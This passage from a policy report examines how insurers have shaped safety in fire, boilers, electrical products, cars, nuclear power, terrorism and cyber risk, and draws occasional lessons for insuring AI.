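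The industry's attitude began to change after a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in 1904. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association, published a model building code the next year and sent engineers to inspect cities' water supplies and fire departments. Insurers could put pressure on a whole city because they set rates together. In Rochester, New York, they could impose a temporary surcharge, often 25% to 33%, on every property owner. This gave voters a reason to support improvements that no single owner could make, such as new water mains. Setting rates together would, however, worry a competition regulator.

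Insurers deserve some credit for the building codes that followed, but other changes had begun well before 1904. In 1852 every American city relied on volunteer firemen, and by 1880 most cities of more than 10,000 people paid theirs, according to *The Development of Municipal Fire Departments in the United States* (1979). The Kent Clark Center's *Disasters & Insurance* summarises the historian Daniel Immerwahr's argument that American cities burned so often because builders used cheap wood when most of Western Europe had switched to brick. As brick, concrete and steel replaced wood, a fire in one building became less likely to spread through the district.

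### Boilers

Steam boilers are a better case for the insurance model. In the 1850s, a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, and factory owners assumed that theirs would explode and kill a worker or two, according to Munich Re, which now owns the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The remedy came from England, where steam users in Manchester formed an association after a disastrous explosion in 1854. The association inspected boilers but paid nothing when one blew up. An English company combined inspections with insurance in 1859, and Hartford brought the combination to the United States in 1866.

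Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around the company's fiftieth anniversary, explains how the business worked. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover would at first have paid $40 a year, or up to $60 if it ran them at higher pressure. By Fitch's time, about half of all premium income went on inspection. Inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous, including cracked plates and overloaded safety valves. Over ten years they found 184,240 dangerous defects. If one in a hundred would otherwise have caused an explosion, the inspectors prevented about 184 explosions a year. That rate is only a guess, and some owners would have found the faults themselves, but preventing even far fewer explosions would be a large benefit.

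The national totals are less favorable to Hartford. It counted 170 boiler explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881). Explosions were nearly twice as frequent as in the 1850s, although Hartford had been inspecting boilers for 14 years. Industry had installed many more boilers by then, and most explosions could have been at plants that Hartford didn't inspect, so the risk per inspected boiler may well have fallen. In the ten years to 2001, boiler and pressure-vessel accidents killed just under 13 people a year in North America, according to ACHR News.

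Several things changed as deaths fell from 259 to 13. Manufacturers replaced wrought iron with steel, and factories replaced many small steam engines with electric motors. Hartford also wrote construction standards in 1888, which the boiler manufacturers' association adopted, as Brennan recounts in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. Massachusetts then made boiler rules law after further explosions, including one at Brockton in 1905 that killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code in 1914. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers opposed its limits on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules. *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (Operations Engineer, 2014) reports that Hartford contributed to the code. In states that adopted it, the code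 also applied to owners who had never bought an insurance policy.

Railroads mostly left their locomotive boilers uninsured, which makes them a useful comparison. After frequent and costly explosions, a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, began to require its approval for the design, construction and inspection of these boilers. Fitch reported a noticeable drop in explosions within a few years. A year or two of figures is thin evidence, but it suggests that inspection can work whether an insurer or a government orders it. Hartford's clearest contribution was to start inspecting boilers 40 years before the Massachusetts rules and to find a way to pay for the inspections.

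Hartford's interest in safety still depended on what it paid in claims. Fitch defined the loss ratio by the money lost in explosions, and explicitly not by their number. Sawmill boilers exploded considerably more often than those of street railways and power companies, but he listed the railways and power companies as the ones with an above-average loss ratio. He thought it was hopeless to try to predict the largest disasters and recommended the best possible inspection instead, much as Trout does for AI.

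### Electricity

After the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, fire insurers began paying William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to test electrical equipment. His laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts it among the bodies that insurers founded and funded to protect cities and their own profits. A manufacturer submits a product, and UL's engineers try to make it overheat, short-circuit or catch fire. If the product passes, the manufacturer may put UL's mark on it, and UL inspects the factory to check that later units match the one it tested. Insurers and city inspectors came to look for the mark, so manufacturers without it had trouble selling their products.

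There is no good estimate of how many fires UL has prevented. Over the same period, electricians needed licences, cities inspected wiring, and fuses and circuit breakers improved. Insurers contributed to some of this too, by helping to write the national electrical code of 1897. Households needed somebody to test appliances, and in the United States insurers did it first, but in Germany an association of electrical engineers ran the testing laboratory.

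Unlike Hartford, which paid when a boiler it had passed exploded, UL pays nothing if a product with its mark burns down a house, although its reputation would suffer. It also charges manufacturers for its tests, so it has the conflict of interest that Zeltser sees in credit rating agencies, yet its mark has kept its value for more than a century. A certifier can apparently do good work without insuring what it certifies, at least when products are simple enough for a failed test to be obvious.

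### Cars

Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, at first to support other groups' safety campaigns. Ten years later William Haddon, who had been the first head of the federal road-safety agency, made it a research organisation. Supporters of the insurance model sometimes point out that American road deaths per mile have fallen by 80% while driving has risen by 200%. Rounded federal statistics make it possible to check this:

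| Year | Miles driven | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 billion | 13,000 | 24.1 |
| 1959 | 700 billion | 36,000 | 5.2 |
| 1970 | 1,110 billion | 53,000 | 4.7 |
| 1995 | 2,420 billion | 42,000 | 1.7 |
| 2019 | 3,260 billion | 36,000 | 1.1 |

The claim is roughly true if the count starts in 1970. By 2019 the death rate had fallen 77% and driving had risen 194%. But the rate had also fallen about 78% between 1921 and 1959, before the institute existed, and then barely moved in the institute's first decade. More than four fifths of the fall after 1970 had happened by 1995, when the institute published its first crash-test ratings.

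Federal rules explain much of the later fall. Congress created a road-safety regulator in 1966, and within two years new cars had to have seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the regulator, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety equipment had saved about 600,000 lives since 1960. Seat belts accounted for more than half of these and front airbags for about 7%. His total excludes lives saved by divided motorways, drunk-driving laws, faster ambulances and better surgery, which are harder to estimate.

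Insurers' largest contribution to car safety may have been a lawsuit. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981. State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, sued along with other insurers, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not given adequate reasons for cancelling it. A new rule in 1984 phased the equipment in but would have lapsed if states with two thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. Carmakers then campaigned for those laws to avoid fitting airbags. At the time only about one driver in seven wore a belt. Congress required airbags in 1991.

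The lawsuit may therefore have saved more lives through seat belts, which weren't the insurers' main concern, than through airbags. No one can say how many lives it saved, because another group might have sued and states might have passed belt laws anyway. The insurers' power in this case also depended on government, since they were enforcing a federal rule. No premium discount would have put airbags in every car.

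The crash ratings have measurably affected car design, and carmakers advertise good results. Trout cites research by the institute linking its headlight ratings to crash rates at night. However, the institute was evaluating its own ratings, and people who choose cars with better headlights may also drive more carefully. The federal agency published its first crash-test results in 1979, 16 years before the institute's ratings, although Ben-Shahar and Logue say that the institute tested and rated cars long before the government did, in a condensed version of their article for the Cato Institute.

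### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument, which does not depend on that date, is that competition gives insurers a reason to find cheap precautions. Suppose a $100 precaution prevents $300 of expected claims. An insurer can require the precaution and cut the premium by $200. The customer and the insurer are then each $100 better off, and the offer attracts business from rivals. Government inspectors, by contrast, usually see only a small sample of what they regulate and lose nothing if they judge a risk badly.

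Insurers also prefer to encourage precautions through prices rather than orders. A safety regulation usually requires the same precaution of everyone, even those for whom it costs more than it is worth. An insurer can instead offer a discount, and owners who can install sprinklers cheaply will take it while others pay the higher premium. Discounts can also reward precautions that protect other people. Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car, deters thieves from stealing any car because they can't tell which ones have it. The owner who buys it gets only part of that benefit, so too few people buy it. Insurers cover many cars and get more of the benefit, and they often give Lojack owners a 20% discount.

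Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays American employees injured at work. An employer's premium rises and falls with its injury record, and they report direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Trout cites another well-measured case, from a 2011 study of underground fuel tanks by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White. When Michigan closed a state fund that paid for cleaning up leaks and left tank owners to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%. The private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, while the state fund had not. But the study compares two ways of paying for leaks, so it can't show that insured owners take more care than uninsured ones.

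The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this view of insurance is too optimistic. They argue that most of what insurers do about safety only repairs part of the damage from moral hazard. They count even the deductible as simply an absence of insurance, since it encourages care by leaving part of the loss uninsured. Insurers also have trouble profiting from prevention. If one insurer spends a year teaching a factory to avoid fires, a rival can offer the safer factory a lower premium without having paid for the teaching, or the factory may decide it needs less insurance.

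The nineteenth-century fire insurers who raised rates instead of reducing losses fit this view well. In a study of car insurance in American states between 1970 and 1998, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that road deaths rose when more drivers had insurance. They also found about 6% more deaths where "no-fault" laws had made drivers less liable for the harm they caused, although Trout notes that the wider research on those laws is inconclusive. Some insurers reduce claims without reducing harm. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly taught the employers how to avoid lawsuits, and cyber insurers have done something similar.

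By Trout's test, insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's prevention outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates. Suppose an uninsured factory can expect $1,000 of boiler damage a year. After buying insurance, the owner grows careless and the expected damage rises to $1,200. If the insurer's inspections prevent $500 of that, the expected damage falls to $700, which is $300 less than without insurance. If they prevent only $150, it falls to $1,050, and the factory is more dangerous than it was without insurance, even though the insurer can truthfully report that its inspections cut losses by an eighth.

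The right comparison is therefore with uninsured factories, which the evidence rarely includes. Fitch says that inspection lowered the loss ratio on insured boilers, which could be true in either version of the example. The test also leaves out the cost of inspections and the value of coverage to the owner, so insurance can be worth buying even when it fails the test.

According to Trout, how much insurance can improve safety depends on why owners took too little care without it. If owners knew the risks and paid for all the harm they caused, they would already take the right amount of care, and an insurer couldn't improve on it. An insurer can improve safety when firms can't pay for a disaster, expect the government to rescue them, underestimate rare events or leave safety research to competitors. It can add less when the likely victims are customers who can judge the product, because they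 will avoid a dangerous one anyway.

How much of that room the insurer uses depends on who it is and what it covers. Trout finds that mutuals have the best record, since the policyholders keep the savings from prevention and put pressure on careless members. Specialist insurers also do well, and Trout says that even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept this. Large policies get more attention than small ones. In pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent releases has sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for rare, serious ones, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced harm. A dominant insurer also has more reason to invest in prevention. (Trout applies the same test to AI developers and concludes that insurance would need a carefully designed legal mandate to pass it.)

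By this reasoning, Hartford probably passed. Factory owners already expected explosions and often paid little when workers died, so insurance was unlikely to make them much less careful. Hartford was a specialist that inspected what it covered, and for 17 years it had no American competitor. Most nineteenth-century fire insurers had many competitors and little reason to spend money on buildings that a rival might cover the following year. They did more once they acted together, although that also let them fix prices.

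Car insurers can influence the design of vehicles more easily than the behavior of drivers. Insurers could share the cost of crash tests, and safer designs reduced claims for all of them. But each driver pays only a small premium, and insurers see little of their driving. In an American study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became about 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so the worst drivers were the least likely to sign up.

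## Nuclear power and terrorism

Insurers of boilers and cars had plenty of accidents to learn from, but nuclear meltdowns and major terrorist attacks are so rare that an insurer may wait decades for its first large claim. That claim may exceed all the premiums it has collected by then. American insurers have covered both risks, and in both cases Congress ended up sharing or limiting the losses. The insurers thought carefully about nuclear accidents before they sold a policy, but they provided terrorism cover for free until September 2001.

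### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Utilities largely refused without affordable insurance, since one bad accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required insurance and capped the industry's liability for accidents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the caps were crucial to establishing the industry, which still considers them a precondition for building new reactors.

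The reactor's owner must pay for all harm to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner gives up most of its legal defences. It can't argue that it took proper care or that a victim was careless, though it can still object if a victim made no reasonable effort to limit the damage. The result is close to strict liability. Victims know whom to sue, and insurers can put all their money behind one policy instead of splitting it across separate policies for the owner, the builder and dozens of suppliers. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

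The money comes in two layers. First, each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, up from $450 million before 2024, as the American Nuclear Society notes. If the damage exceeds that, every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million each. The law calls these payments retrospective premiums, because nobody pays them until an accident has happened. A surcharge of up to 5% can follow if a court finds that the two layers may not be enough. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that licenses the reactors, counts 95 of them in the scheme:

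| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy at the site | | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.0 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

That total is also the cap on the industry's liability for one accident.

The second layer works like a mutual insurer that Congress forced on the industry. No reactor has to pay more than $24.7 million a year, so the whole industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year and take nearly seven years to pay in full. Victims might not have to wait that long, since the NRC can ask Congress to advance the money and recover it with interest from the later payments.

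Owners might also be unable to pay. A witness told the U.S. Senate in 2002 that one accident could lead to shutdowns at many reactors, and that a company with a large fleet would then lack the revenue to pay its share. Japan's experience makes this plausible. By May 2012, 14 months after the Fukushima disaster, every reactor in the country had shut down. An American company with 20 reactors could owe $3.2 billion just as its reactors stopped earning revenue. The NRC can guarantee the payments in return for a lien on the plant, but the lien would be worth little if the reactor weren't allowed to run.

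### Above the cap

Nobody has promised to pay victims more than the $16.3 billion. For losses above that amount, the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* commits Congress only to review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. Yet Trout describes the Act as providing a backstop for excess losses, and others, including CSIS in its proposal for AI, often cite it as a model for a government backstop.

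Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the law gives the president 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggestions for where the money could come from, and at least one compensation plan. Special rules limit Senate debate on a plan to ten hours, so opponents can't filibuster it, though they can still vote it down. Congress can also make the nuclear industry pay, because the statute preserves its power to tax reactor owners for this purpose. In the meantime, the court must approve any payments beyond the first 15% of the fund, so that early claimants don't use it up.

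The cap therefore protects reactor owners automatically, but victims are compensated for damages above it only if Congress approves the money. The Congressional Research Service says that the NRC indemnifies owners against these damages, but that any payment would need congressional approval and the Act names no source of funds.

The confusion may come from the Act's early history, when the government did promise indemnity automatically. A White House memo on the 1975 amendments, held by the Ford Library, divides the $560 million limit at the time into $125 million of private insurance and $435 million of government indemnity. Congress then moved the burden to the industry. *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1974), another Ford Library memo, describes a bill from the year before with the same purpose. The government still promises indemnity to any operator that the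 NRC requires to carry less than $560 million of cover, but large reactors now have to carry far more.

Small reactors still benefit from government indemnity. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, below the 100-megawatt threshold for the second layer of coverage. According to the Congressional Research Service, one policy of up to $74 million would cover all six. The government would pay the next $486 million, and liability would be capped at $560 million. The plant would produce almost half as much electricity as a typical large reactor, with about a thirtieth of the liability. The NRC has been studying whether to require more coverage.

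In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Reactors licensed before then keep their protection for as long as they run.

### Inspections and surcharges

One pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells all the first-layer insurance. Its members are ordinary American insurers and reinsurers who each take a share of the risk. In 2025, sites with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million each for $500 million of cover.

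ANI's engineers inspect each site and give it an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. They share their reports and recommendations with the owner. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) explains why this arrangement avoids some of the usual obstacles to prevention. The insurance is compulsory and ANI is the only seller, so an owner who dislikes the advice can't switch insurers, and a rival can't wait for ANI to make a plant safer and then offer its owner a lower price.

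ANI's ratings correlate with the NRC's reports on the plants and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, so its engineers can evidently tell better plants from worse ones. But the surcharges probably do little to make plants safer, because the premiums are small relative to a plant's revenue. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $315 million at $40 each. Doubling its premium would cost the owner less than the sales lost in a day and a half of shutdown.

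Pressure from other reactor owners probably matters more. A large accident anywhere would cost each of them up to $158 million per reactor and might turn the public against all of them. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that covers damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to belong to INPO. In one case Trout recounts, a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO passed them to the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs. Trout credits INPO's success partly to the constant threat of government regulation.

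### One in 400, or one in 20,000

Trout's most striking evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe comes from estimates of the risk of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. In 1975 the government-commissioned Rasmussen report put the chance at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). A 1981 study found that insurers' premiums implied a chance of about 1 in 400. For a country with 100 reactors, the first figure means an accident every 200 years on average, and the second an accident about every four. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual events supported the insurers' figure over the government's.

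A premium has to cover expenses, small claims, capital and a margin for uncertainty as well as expected losses from meltdowns, so anyone who treats the whole premium as expected meltdown losses will overestimate how often the insurer expects a meltdown. The implied yearly chance of a core-damage accident is *rP*/(*sL*), where *P* is the annual premium, *L* is the policy limit, *r* is the share of the premium meant for core-damage claims, and *s* is the share of the limit that an average accident would use up.

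The 2025 premium of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover gives these results:

| Share of premium for core-damage claims | Accidents use the whole limit | Accidents use half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 455 | 1 in 227 |
| 50% | 1 in 909 | 1 in 455 |
| 20% | 1 in 2,273 | 1 in 1,136 |
| 2% | 1 in 22,727 | 1 in 11,364 |

The top row happens to be close to the 1981 result. Trout doesn't say how much of the premium that study treated as expected claims, so the study may already have corrected for extra charges. If it didn't, a realistic correction would still leave the insurers' estimate of accident risk well above the government's. An insurer that set aside half its premium for these claims would have expected an accident every 800 reactor-years, and one that set aside a fifth would have expected one every 2,000. Extra charges could easily have inflated the insurers' estimate by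 a factor of two to five, but probably not by 50, which would explain the whole gap only if insurers had set aside 2 cents of each premium dollar for core damage.

The timing of the two studies is a more serious problem. Three Mile Island melted down between them, when American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years in total. One accident in 500 reactor-years is close to the insurers' figure. If the 1981 study used premiums set after the accident, the insurers simply had evidence that did not exist in 1975.

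The record since 1992 is also less favorable to the insurers. The United States has had about 100 reactors for four decades, which adds up to well over 4,000 reactor-years when earlier years are included, and Three Mile Island is still the only meltdown at a large plant. (Fermi 1, a small experimental plant near Detroit, had a partial meltdown in 1966.) One accident in 4,000 reactor-years is a tenth of the rate implied by the insurers' premiums and five times the rate the government estimated. The later record doesn't support the government's 1975 estimate, because that estimate was for reactors as they were before the industry changed its equipment and training in response to Three Mile Island. The insurers were probably closer to the truth about the reactors of the 1970s, but would probably be too cautious about the safer ones that followed.

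American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has made money and now passes less of its risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence. But the cover private insurers offer has shrunk in real terms, despite almost 70 years of good results. They offered $60 million in 1957, the equivalent of nearly $700 million today, and now offer less than that.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania remains the largest test of the Act. ANI's predecessors had $140 million of cover available and were ready to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Their adjusters handed out money for living expenses and asked people to return what they didn't use, and some families returned several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action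 over economic losses. They had paid about $71 million, including legal costs, by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

Cleaning up the reactor took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion. The owner's property insurance covered around $300 million, and much of the rest came from its customers, other utilities, and the federal and state governments. The $71 million paid for none of the clean-up, because liability insurance compensates the public and not the owner of the damaged plant. Supporters of the insurance model sometimes say, wrongly, that private insurance paid for the whole clean-up.

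The NRC was worried enough about this gap that it changed its rules to require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, to pay for making a damaged reactor safe and decontaminating it. NEIL is the only company that sells this insurance. Insurers had handled the public's claims quickly and well, but a regulator had to make owners buy enough cover for their own clean-up.

No accident has ever used up the first layer, so the second layer and the procedure in Congress remain untested.

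### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics say that the cap lets nuclear companies avoid part of the cost of their business. *Inadequate Accident Insurance*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group Clamshell Alliance, calls the arrangement a subsidy because the required insurance wouldn't begin to cover a serious accident. The Fukushima accident supports the claim that the coverage is too small. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public there exceeded $90 billion. Three reactors released radiation, and a similar accident in the United States could call on the second layer three times, for a total of $47.8 billion, or about half of the damage at Fukushima.

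The Act's supporters reply that victims get money from a guaranteed fund sooner than they would through an ordinary lawsuit, and at little cost to taxpayers. Unlimited liability would also do victims little good if the accident left the utility unable to pay. Trout makes a similar argument for combining a cap with compulsory insurance. If lawmakers set the cap well above what the company could pay by itself, victims do better than under unlimited liability that the company can't meet.

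This answer is good for a small utility but weaker for the largest American reactor owners, several of which are worth more than $16 billion and could pay for more of the harm they caused. The owner of the damaged reactor also pays no more into the second layer than any other owner. With only that one reactor, it would contribute about 1% of the money, and careful companies would pay most of the rest.

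The size of the subsidy depends on whether one counts the cost of keeping capital ready for a disaster. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $100 billion, of which $84 billion falls above the cap. The expected uncovered loss is $840,000 per reactor a year, or about 11 cents per megawatt-hour, which is tiny compared with a price of $40. Now suppose that private investors had to hold the $84 billion ready and charged 8% a year, as in the hospital example. That would cost $6.7 billion a year, or $71 million per reactor, and add about $9 to each megawatt-hour, causing some plants to close. Critics who think the industry should pay for that capital see a large subsidy, while supporters who think the government can borrow after a disaster see a small one. The same disagreement arose over the 100 hospitals sharing a model, and the nuclear record can't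 settle it because no American accident has come near the cap.

### Terrorism before and after September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies without charging for it. They hadn't reacted much to earlier attacks, in the United States and abroad, that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September then caused about $80 billion of damage, of which $32.5 billion was insured. At the time, they were the most expensive event in insurance history.

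With their capital depleted, insurers and reinsurers rushed to exclude terrorism or charge heavily for it, and they cut back on other kinds of cover too. Trout gives the example of Chicago's O'Hare Airport, which had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million, more than 275 times the previous price per dollar of cover.

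No evidence about terrorism could justify a change of that size in a few months. An insurer that believed the new price was fair would have to believe the old one had been more than 99% too low. The new price probably reflected fear and a shortage of capital as much as any estimate of the risk. It did damage well beyond insurance, because banks generally won't lend on a large building that isn't insured. The bankers' association says in *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) that insurers and reinsurers abandoned the market.

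### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, or TRIA, in 2002. Insurers must offer their commercial customers terrorism cover, and in return the government shares the losses from a large attack. The process has several steps:

- The Treasury secretary has to certify the event as an act of terrorism, which requires at least $5 million of losses.
- The government pays nothing unless the industry's losses from certified acts pass a trigger of $200 million in a year.
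- Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the previous year in the relevant kinds of insurance.
- Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
- Payments stop when total losses reach $100 billion in a year. Beyond that cap, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.

For example, an insurer that earned $5 billion in premiums has a deductible of $1 billion. If it receives $6 billion in claims from an attack, it pays the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $5 billion, for a total of $2 billion. The government pays the other $4 billion.

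The Treasury can then recover its money through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country, a process known as recoupment. Recoupment is compulsory when the attack is small enough for the industry to absorb over time, and the Treasury must then collect 140% of the amount due. The Treasury can choose whether to recoup the part of a loss beyond what the industry can absorb.

TRIA comes much closer than Price-Anderson to an automatic government payment. Once the secretary has certified an attack and losses have passed the trigger, insurers are paid without a vote in Congress. The government charges no premium in advance, which keeps terrorism cover cheap but gives insurers free reinsurance. It also means that any later surcharge applies to the policy on a warehouse in Nebraska as well as one on a skyscraper in Manhattan. The deductible and the 20% share still leave insurers with enough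 at stake to care which buildings they cover. Trout finds some evidence that insurers now charge different industries different prices. Specialist firms sell them computer models of attacks, which underwriters regard as very uncertain but better than nothing.

No attack has triggered the programme, so nobody knows how well it would work. Congress created it for three years and has renewed it four times. The latest renewal runs out at the end of 2027, and both chambers have voted for another. The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15 on 29 June 2026. That bill would double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million from 2029 and require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it has begun to consider an event (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The Senate passed a different bill without opposition on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full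 Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would extend the programme to 2034, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). In early October the two chambers had not yet agreed on a common text.

The industry wants the extension of TRIA settled long before the deadline. BOMA International (2026), which represents owners of commercial buildings, says that policies sold in 2027 may include notices that terrorism cover will end with the programme. It also says that some borrowers fell into technical default on their loans when Congress let TRIA lapse for two weeks around New Year 2015. BOMA is lobbying for the extension, so its account may be too pessimistic. Still, insurers are asking for the government to stay involved after having 25 years to build a market that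 works without it.

### Risks that insurers never considered

Trout distinguishes risks that insurers know about but can't measure well from risks they never considered. He places nuclear meltdowns in the first group and the scale of the September 2001 attacks in the second. He thinks insurers handle the first group competently and fail badly with the second.

Life insurers got through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well because they had modelled epidemics for years and European regulators made them hold capital against one. Insurers that covered companies against interruptions to their business took heavy losses because they had not examined what a pandemic would do to their policies. They had not foreseen that governments would close shops and offices for months, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts disagreed.

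An insurer that knows about a risk can protect itself even if its estimate is poor, by adding a margin to the price, inspecting, excluding the worst cases or setting a limit. ANI could have been wrong by a factor of ten about meltdowns without losing more than $500 million at any one site. An insurer that hasn't thought of a risk does none of this. It also fails to notice that one event could bring claims on policies it priced separately, as happened in 2001, when the same attacks destroyed aircraft and buildings, closed businesses, and killed people who had life insurance. Most AI cover now in force is like terrorism cover before 2001 in that insurers haven't charged for it, although they now know about the risk.

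One reason to be careful with Trout's distinction is that insurers' profits are much of the evidence that they price known risks well. Profits prove little about pricing in nuclear power, because an insurer of rare catastrophes can undercharge for decades without finding out.

American insurers had good reason to consider terrorism before the 2001 attacks. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. That same year, British insurers and their government set up a shared fund, Pool Re, because bombs in London had driven reinsurers out of the market. Both events were public knowledge. Some American insurers may have seen the danger but kept quiet, since the first company to charge for terrorism cover would have lost customers to rivals that still included it for free. Better forecasting wouldn't have solved that problem. ANI doesn't face it, because it has no competitors and the law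 requires its customers to buy insurance.

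## Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from cyberattacks and computer failures, such as the cost of restoring data, lost sales while systems are down, and lawsuits from customers over stolen data. It is the closest precedent for insuring AI. The product is new, the technology it covers changes every year, and attackers study a company's defences and adapt to them. Companies in every industry also depend on the same few operating systems and cloud services, so one fault can affect thousands of policyholders at once, like the faulty model in the example of the 100 hospitals.

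### From silent cover to separate policies

Insurers began selling policies against internet attacks in the late 1990s. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides the market's history into phases of experimentation, data breaches and ransomware. The second phase grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies disclose thefts of residents' personal information. People who learned of a theft could sue, and insurers offered to pay the company's legal fees and settlements. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, later became the main worry.

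Companies could also claim for cyberattacks under ordinary property policies, often to the insurer's surprise. The industry calls this silent cyber cover. Like terrorism cover before 2001, it exposed insurers to a risk they had mostly not charged for.

The bill came in June 2017, when malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and wiped data at about 300 companies. At the drug maker Merck it infected 10,000 computers in 90 seconds and eventually 40,000, according to Stibbe's *Reliance on war exclusion clause after cyberattack fails*. Property Claim Services (PCS), which estimates losses for the insurance industry, put the total insured loss at just over $3 billion. About 90% of it fell on policies that insurers had never designed for cyberattacks, as Evans (2018), in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*, reported. PCS attributed $2 billion of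 the total to Merck, of which only $250 million came under express cyber cover. (Merck itself put its damage at about $1.4 billion, so the estimate for the whole industry may be too high.)

Regulators and insurers then set out to end silent cover. In January 2019 the British regulator told insurers to plan how to reduce their unintended exposure. That July, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell specialist cover, told its members to state clearly in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The rule took effect for property policies in January 2020 and for other kinds in stages through July 2021, according to Marsh's *Silent Cyber Recent Clarifications in Traditional Insurance Lines*.

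Many policyholders denied that the old policies were unclear. The law firm Covington's *The Noise About Silent Cyber Insurance Coverage* (2020) explains their argument that an "all-risk" policy covers every cause of loss it doesn't exclude, so it covers cyberattacks even if it doesn't mention them. Merck's policy supports them, since it expressly covered damage to data and software. Covington also warned that the new exclusions could leave gaps in coverage. Cyber policies commonly exclude injury and physical damage, so if a hacker made a factory's furnace overheat and burn the building down, the owner's property and cyber policies might both exclude the loss.

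### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Most of Merck's 30 insurers and reinsurers refused to pay, according to Treasury & Risk's *Merck Sues Insurers for Failing to Cover Losses in Cyberattack* (2019). Their policies excluded acts of war, and the American and British governments had blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Merck sued, and New Jersey courts ruled in its favour because they read the exclusion as applying to military action. The insurers still contesting the claim settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and before the state's highest court could rule.

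A war exclusion applies based on who attacked and why, even though an insurer's solvency depends on how many policyholders the attack hits. The exclusion might apply if government hackers damage a single company, a claim the insurer could easily afford. It might not apply if a criminal gang disables a large cloud provider, and the insurer could then owe money to thousands of customers. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out this mismatch in 2020, arguing that the exclusions were vague and broad enough to make companies doubt that cyber insurance was worth buying, yet still left insurers exposed to some catastrophes.

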